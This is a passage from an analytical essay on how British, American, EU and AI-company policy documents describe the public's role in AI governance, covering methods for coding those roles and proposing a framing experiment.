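A sentence can give the public an active or passive role regardless of the voice of its verb. In "Citizens will benefit from the threshold", the verb is active but citizens only receive something, while in "The threshold will be chosen by citizens", the verb is passive but citizens make the decision. A computer program that used passive verbs to identify passive roles would therefore misclassify both sentences.

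Researchers also have to decide which words refer to the public, since "users", "society", "humanity" and "we" may all do so. They should also look for places where people are left out. For example, an official who writes that "thresholds will be agreed" has not said who will agree them.

Two people should mark the same text separately, because some of these judgements are subjective. Suppose they agree on 80 of 100 mentions, and each marks 60 as beneficiary, 20 as audience, 10 as adviser and five as each of the other two roles. They would agree on about 41.5 mentions by chance (100 × (0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.05² + 0.05²)). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.415)/(1 − 0.415), or 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement. That is fairly good, but the 20 disputed mentions may be the most important ones, such as those where people "give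 input" and it is unclear whether they are advising or deciding.

### The institute's first paper

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) mentions "the public" or "the broader public" four times, not counting phrases such as "public safety". The public is an audience in two of these, where the department wants to share findings with it and close "insight gaps" between it and others. It is an adviser in another, where the institute might help create a way for people to report harms from AI. The public could have either role in the fourth, which is about channels for exchanging information, but it doesn't make decisions in any of them.

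The meaning of "we" is less clear. In her foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote that AI is a human creation "that we have the power to shape and direct", where "we" seems to mean humanity. In the next sentence, she wrote that "we" are choosing to be proactive, which is why Britain is building the institute, so "we" now means the government.

But counting mentions of "the public" misses the most participatory parts of the paper. The department suggested that the institute might build "platforms to solicit collective input and participation in model training and risk assessment" and research ways to enable "broader input into core development decisions". These were only examples of possible projects, and the department did not say whose input it meant. Still, they show that its officials had thought of people as participants as well as an audience.

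If the institute's mission treated the public as an actor, it might be "to help the people of Britain decide which risks from advanced AI to accept, by telling them early what new models can do". The institute could run the same tests under this mission, but it would fail if it gave ministers a perfect forecast that nobody else saw until the ministers had decided.

The new sentence would also be misleading unless the law changed. The institute has no power over releases, so it could not give the public any, even with a better mission statement.

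### After the change of name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that governments "are not passive bystanders in the AI revolution" and have agency in how AI shapes society. He mentioned citizens three times, saying that the government protects them from crime, that a new team will study threats to them, and that countries "deliver for" them. He described the government as having agency and the public as receiving safety and prosperity. Defenders of delegation would reply that the people exercise their own agency through the government they elect.

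The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, uses "the public" twice to describe its work on its website, both times in the phrase "keep the public safe". The official mission on its government page is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of the public. A mission that gave the public an active role might be to equip the public and its governments to decide how much risk to accept.

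Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, reports that the institute also moved away from the phrase "public accountability" and towards language about keeping the public safe and secure. In 2023 the department had said that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". This change may matter more than how often the institute mentions the public, because accountability lets people demand an explanation from the institute, whereas they can be kept safe without doing anything.

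The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers AI's influence on people's opinions and its spread through important services, as well as security risks. Rachovitsa therefore goes a little too far in thinking that the institute now deals only with security risks. The institute plans to concentrate on sectors where people may encounter AI in ways "that they cannot necessarily control or consent to". Advocates of participation make a similar complaint, but the institute plans to respond by tracking how people use AI, through data, interviews and field observations, and then informing policymakers and working on solutions with experts.

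In this work the public is mainly a subject of study, a role that the five-part scheme leaves out. The institute surveyed more than 1,000 people about chatbots that behave like humans, and most British respondents thought that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human. A survey like this makes people advisers only if somebody uses their answers. When the institute lists future research topics, it repeatedly says that it may add others after consulting "subject matter experts" and considering government priorities. Elsewhere it says that its list of risks may change as it gathers input from "society", but it doesn't explain how.

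These comparisons are suggestive at most. Even if half of the institute's mentions of the public described people in an active role, a page with two mentions would include no such description a quarter of the time. A policy paper also has room for possibilities that a short web page leaves out.

Ministers' more recent language is mixed. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not accept a future in which working people bear the costs of progress "they had no power to shape", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*. This treats exclusion as a wrong in itself. But the measures he described (stronger cyber defences, new laws where necessary and British expertise) would protect working people without giving them more power. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised benefits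 "in every postcode" and, partly in response to workers' concerns, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. It did not mention a role for workers in the study.

At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, expressed the delegation view when he told MPs that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists the guardrails he wants other countries to accept. Under them, developers tell governments and the public about the risks, independent experts check the developers, and the public can be confident in AI. The AI Security Institute (2026) had set out the growing risks in a letter to Burnham, which Downing Street published the day after it was dated. People could therefore read the same warning as the prime minister, which is a real gain in openness, but publishing the letter informed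 them without giving them a say.

Burnham's main principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Everyone can agree with that partly because it doesn't specify which humans, so it would be met even if five chief executives controlled every powerful model.

### Washington and Brussels

*America's AI Action Plan*, published by the Trump administration in July 2025, describes American workers as beneficiaries. It calls them "central" to its policy and promises that they and their families will gain from AI. The plan also treats the public as an adviser by having officials ask businesses and "the public at large" which federal regulations hinder AI, but not which are too weak. For the national security risks of frontier models, it relies on government evaluators working with the developers.

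More than 10,000 people and organisations commented before the administration wrote the plan, so the public had more of a role in preparing it than its wording suggests. It can be hard to tell whether comments like these change anything, as the American consultation on open models shows.

The European Union's AI Act has similar language about protection. Under Article 1, the Act's purposes are to improve the EU's internal market and promote trustworthy AI, while ensuring "a high level of protection" of health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act's term for people on the receiving end of an AI system is "affected persons".

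But the Act also lets anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken its rules complain to a national authority, and it lets people subject to certain decisions based on high-risk systems demand an explanation. Under the five-part scheme, these people are at least advisers, and they are actors if the authority has to answer them. For the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, the Act expressly gives companies that build products on those models a right to complain, but it has no equivalent provision for the public. The Act therefore gives people a more active role with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applications, than with frontier models that might endanger their lives.

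### What larger studies found

In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues studied 49 AI policy documents from the EU and the United States, published between 2016 and 2018. Six people coded passages about the roles of the state and society, looking for "frames", or stories about what has gone wrong and how to fix it.

Official documents about AI show a lot of enthusiasm for public participation. Many blamed problems on a few powerful companies and proposed a more active state and wide public engagement as remedies. A report for the French government, for example, called for an inclusive forum to help society "democratically determine" which forms of AI were appropriate. This counts against the idea that official writing about AI always portrays the public as passive.

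But the collection also included documents from think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups, some of which campaign for participation. The documents dealt with AI policy in general, whereas a security institute writes about weapons and cyberattacks. The researchers did not publish a count of the roles that the public played, so the study does not show how much of the enthusiasm came from governments.

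Ulnicane and colleagues also found that the documents paid little attention to the well-known problems of engagement, such as its cost, the difficulty of reaching agreement and the danger that powerful interests take over. Industry had most of the influence in the European Commission's expert group on AI, for example, even though the Commission chose the group's 52 members through an open process. Critics dismissed the group's ethics guidelines as a way to delay binding rules.

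Christopher Wilson's *Public Engagement and AI* (2022) focused on national AI strategies and the values they expressed. He found that public engagement was marginal in them compared with technical and economic aims. A government can praise public engagement while giving it a very small role.

AI companies also write about the public's role. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 documents, 25 each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which they found by searching the companies' websites for words such as "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They found that the companies divided responsibility for safety among themselves, governments and users, but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. The companies expected users to report problems, obey rules against misuse and avoid trusting a model too much. In the five-part scheme, that makes users both advisers and sources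 of risk.

OpenAI wrote in one of the documents that everyone affected by AI should have "a significant say" in how it develops, which goes further than the British institute ever has. Google wrote that leaving some of the most transformative uses to companies would be "undemocratic". De and colleagues argue that Google strengthened its authority over everything else by treating these uses as exceptions. They could be right, but if a company builds its authority both when it claims power and when it disclaims it, nothing it wrote could count against this kind of reading.

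### "We Must Act Now"

In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI may transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did, and calls on "economists, policymakers and technology leaders" to build institutions that steer AI in a direction that "benefits society". Landemore asks who the "we" in the title is, and points out that the statement mentions society only once, as a beneficiary and not as a participant.

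Her reading is accurate. The same sentence also says that AI should "complement" humans, but this gives people no additional role. A version that treated the public as an actor might call for "citizens, with the help of economists, policymakers and technology leaders, to decide what AI is for". The original assumes that people agree on what benefits society and need experts to achieve it, while the new version would have citizens decide what the benefit should be.

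The signatories could fairly reply that four sentences cannot cover everything and that policymakers answer to voters, but they did name technology leaders, who are not elected.

Landemore makes similar criticisms of two widely read forecasts. She thinks *AI 2027*, which describes a race to superintelligence, treats the public as a population that elites protect, and *Europe 2031* treats it at best as an audience to mobilise behind a plan. Her criticism is less fair to *AI 2027*, which predicts what might happen. Its omission of the public from the decisions could reflect an expectation that governments and companies would leave the public out.

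### Treating doubt as ignorance

Officials who see the public as an audience may assume that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. Researchers call this assumption the deficit model, and its best-known critic is the British sociologist Brian Wynne.

Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when rain left radioactive caesium on their hills. Government scientists expected the contamination to fade quickly, so they restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep for three weeks. They had relied on research into clay soils, which trap caesium. In the acidic, peaty soil of the hills, plants kept absorbing it, and some restrictions lasted until 2012.

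In *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), Wynne argued that the farmers had good reasons for their distrust. The scientists had been confident and wrong, and had ignored what farmers knew about their own land and animals. In one experiment, the scientists kept sheep in small fenced plots. The farmers warned that hill sheep used to roaming would do badly there, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. More education about radiation would not have made the farmers trust the scientists.

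Someone who opposes the release of a frontier model may know what it can do and still doubt that the developer will put safety before profit. A leaflet about how language models work would not address that doubt, or the widespread worry in the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll that the government favours the technology sector.

Ignorance explains some opposition to technology. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the strongest opponents of genetically modified food knew the least about it but thought they knew the most. Across many countries, people who know more about science tend to view it slightly more favourably. Officials should correct factual mistakes without assuming that every objection is based on one.

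The current British documents mostly avoid the deficit model. In its research agenda, the AI Security Institute says the government must deal with serious risks to build public trust, so it treats distrust as a response to real danger. But in the same sentence it wants to "ensure safe adoption", which leaves little room for people who understand the risks and still prefer not to adopt the technology. Wynne warned in 2006 that institutions could move from blaming a lack of knowledge to blaming a lack of trust, and then consult people to restore it. Such an institution has still decided in advance that the public's attitude is what needs to change.

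### Whether the wording affects legitimacy

Wording could damage legitimacy directly by expressing a low opinion of people's standing, but "keep the public safe" seems to do this only where people already have little power. The phrase is therefore better evidence of a legitimacy problem than a cause of one. An English law of 1623 on time limits for lawsuits grouped married women with children and people of unsound mind, which was demeaning mostly because married women could not legally sue on their own. "Keep the public safe" does not take power away from anyone. A union leader could promise to keep workers safe without insulting them, because the workers elected the leader and can vote on what the union does.

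In practice, wording may also narrow whom officials invite. If a research agenda mentions only subject matter experts, officials organising a workshop will probably invite only them. The institute's advisory board fits this pattern, since its website describes the members as national security and machine learning leaders.

But governments may invite people first and change their wording afterwards. By September 2023, the taskforce that became the institute had partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project, the nonprofit that worked on Anthropic's public constitution, and was bringing in two of its leaders to help design tests of AI's social effects. Two months later, the department wrote about "collective input". To show that wording changes who gets invited, researchers would need cases in which the wording changed first, for reasons unrelated to the people invited.

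Wording might also shape what people expect. If a government always describes them as people it protects, they may stop thinking they could influence AI safety. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll, those who expected the most harm from AI felt least able to influence its governance, but few of them can have read the institute's research agenda, so its wording probably didn't cause this. Officials are more likely to absorb this language, because they read one another's documents. Ulnicane and colleagues note that governments reviewed other countries' AI policies while writing their own, so a phrase that leaves the public out could spread from one government to another.

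The most serious danger is that the wording hides a choice between values. "Keep the public safe" sounds like a technical task, but it leaves out how safe, from what, and what should be given up for it. One way to test a document is to look for those answers. The American law on air pollution is just as vague about protecting public health, but it requires an agency to choose a number and defend it. The British institute's documents contain no such number and do not say who will choose one, so a reader could easily miss that someone must make this choice.

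Governments can use protective language without hiding their choices. Kyle openly left bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's work, so people could see his choice and object to it, as Rachovitsa did.

### Protection, genre and empty promises

Protecting people is one of the main duties of any government, so governments can reasonably describe the public as beneficiaries of AI safety work. A safety institute that never mentioned keeping people safe would be alarming. But the duty to protect people doesn't explain why they should have no other role. Residents benefit from a fire brigade, and they can also help decide how many fire stations to pay for, even though they cannot vote on how to fight a fire.

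The wording may also reflect the kind of document, since a mission statement describes what an organisation does for people, while a consultation paper is meant to collect their views. It would be fairer to compare the AI institute with similar expert bodies. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on which treatments England's health service should pay for, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public in 2002. NICE asked the council about values, such as whether to give more weight to severely ill patients, and left the clinical evidence to specialists. So a technical body in the same country could give the public an advisory role and write about it. However, NICE influences how the health service spends money, while the AI institute mainly does research, so the institute has fewer decisions to share.

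A government might respond to these criticisms by changing only its language, and that could make things worse. The US Constitution presents "We the People" as the actor, but when it was adopted, most Americans could not vote and hundreds of thousands were enslaved. OpenAI's promise of "a significant say" for everyone sounds far more democratic than the British government's "keep the public safe", but OpenAI's public-input exercises have stayed advisory. Readers of the British phrase can at least correctly infer that the government does not plan to give the public a decision. Later generations did use "We the People" to demand what it promised, so even an empty promise can help people who are able to organise around it, though this is a slow way to get a say over a frontier model.

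### What an experiment would need to show

None of this evidence isolates the effect of the wording. The document studies don't measure how anyone reacted to the texts, and governments that write about the public differently usually treat it differently too.

The best-known experiments on similar wording are about other subjects, and their results conflict. Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported in 2011 that asking people about "being a voter" instead of "voting" raised turnout in a New Jersey election from 79 to 90 per cent. Alan Gerber and colleagues tested the same change on several thousand people in 2014 and found no effect. Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky found in 2010 that people blamed a woman more for a fire after reading that she had toppled a candle than after reading that the candle had toppled. This suggests that readers can hold a person less responsible when a text doesn't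 say who acted, which might also happen when officials don't say who chose a risk threshold.

An experiment could show each person one of four announcements of the same AI safety threshold. In two, an agency would have set the threshold alone, and in the other two a citizens' assembly would have helped. One announcement in each pair would describe the public as people the threshold protects, and the other as people who share responsibility for AI's future. Researchers could then compare the effect of the wording with the effect of real participation, and see whether participatory language backfires when the agency decided alone. The wording would probably have a small effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two announcements, researchers would need about 1,570 readers for each.
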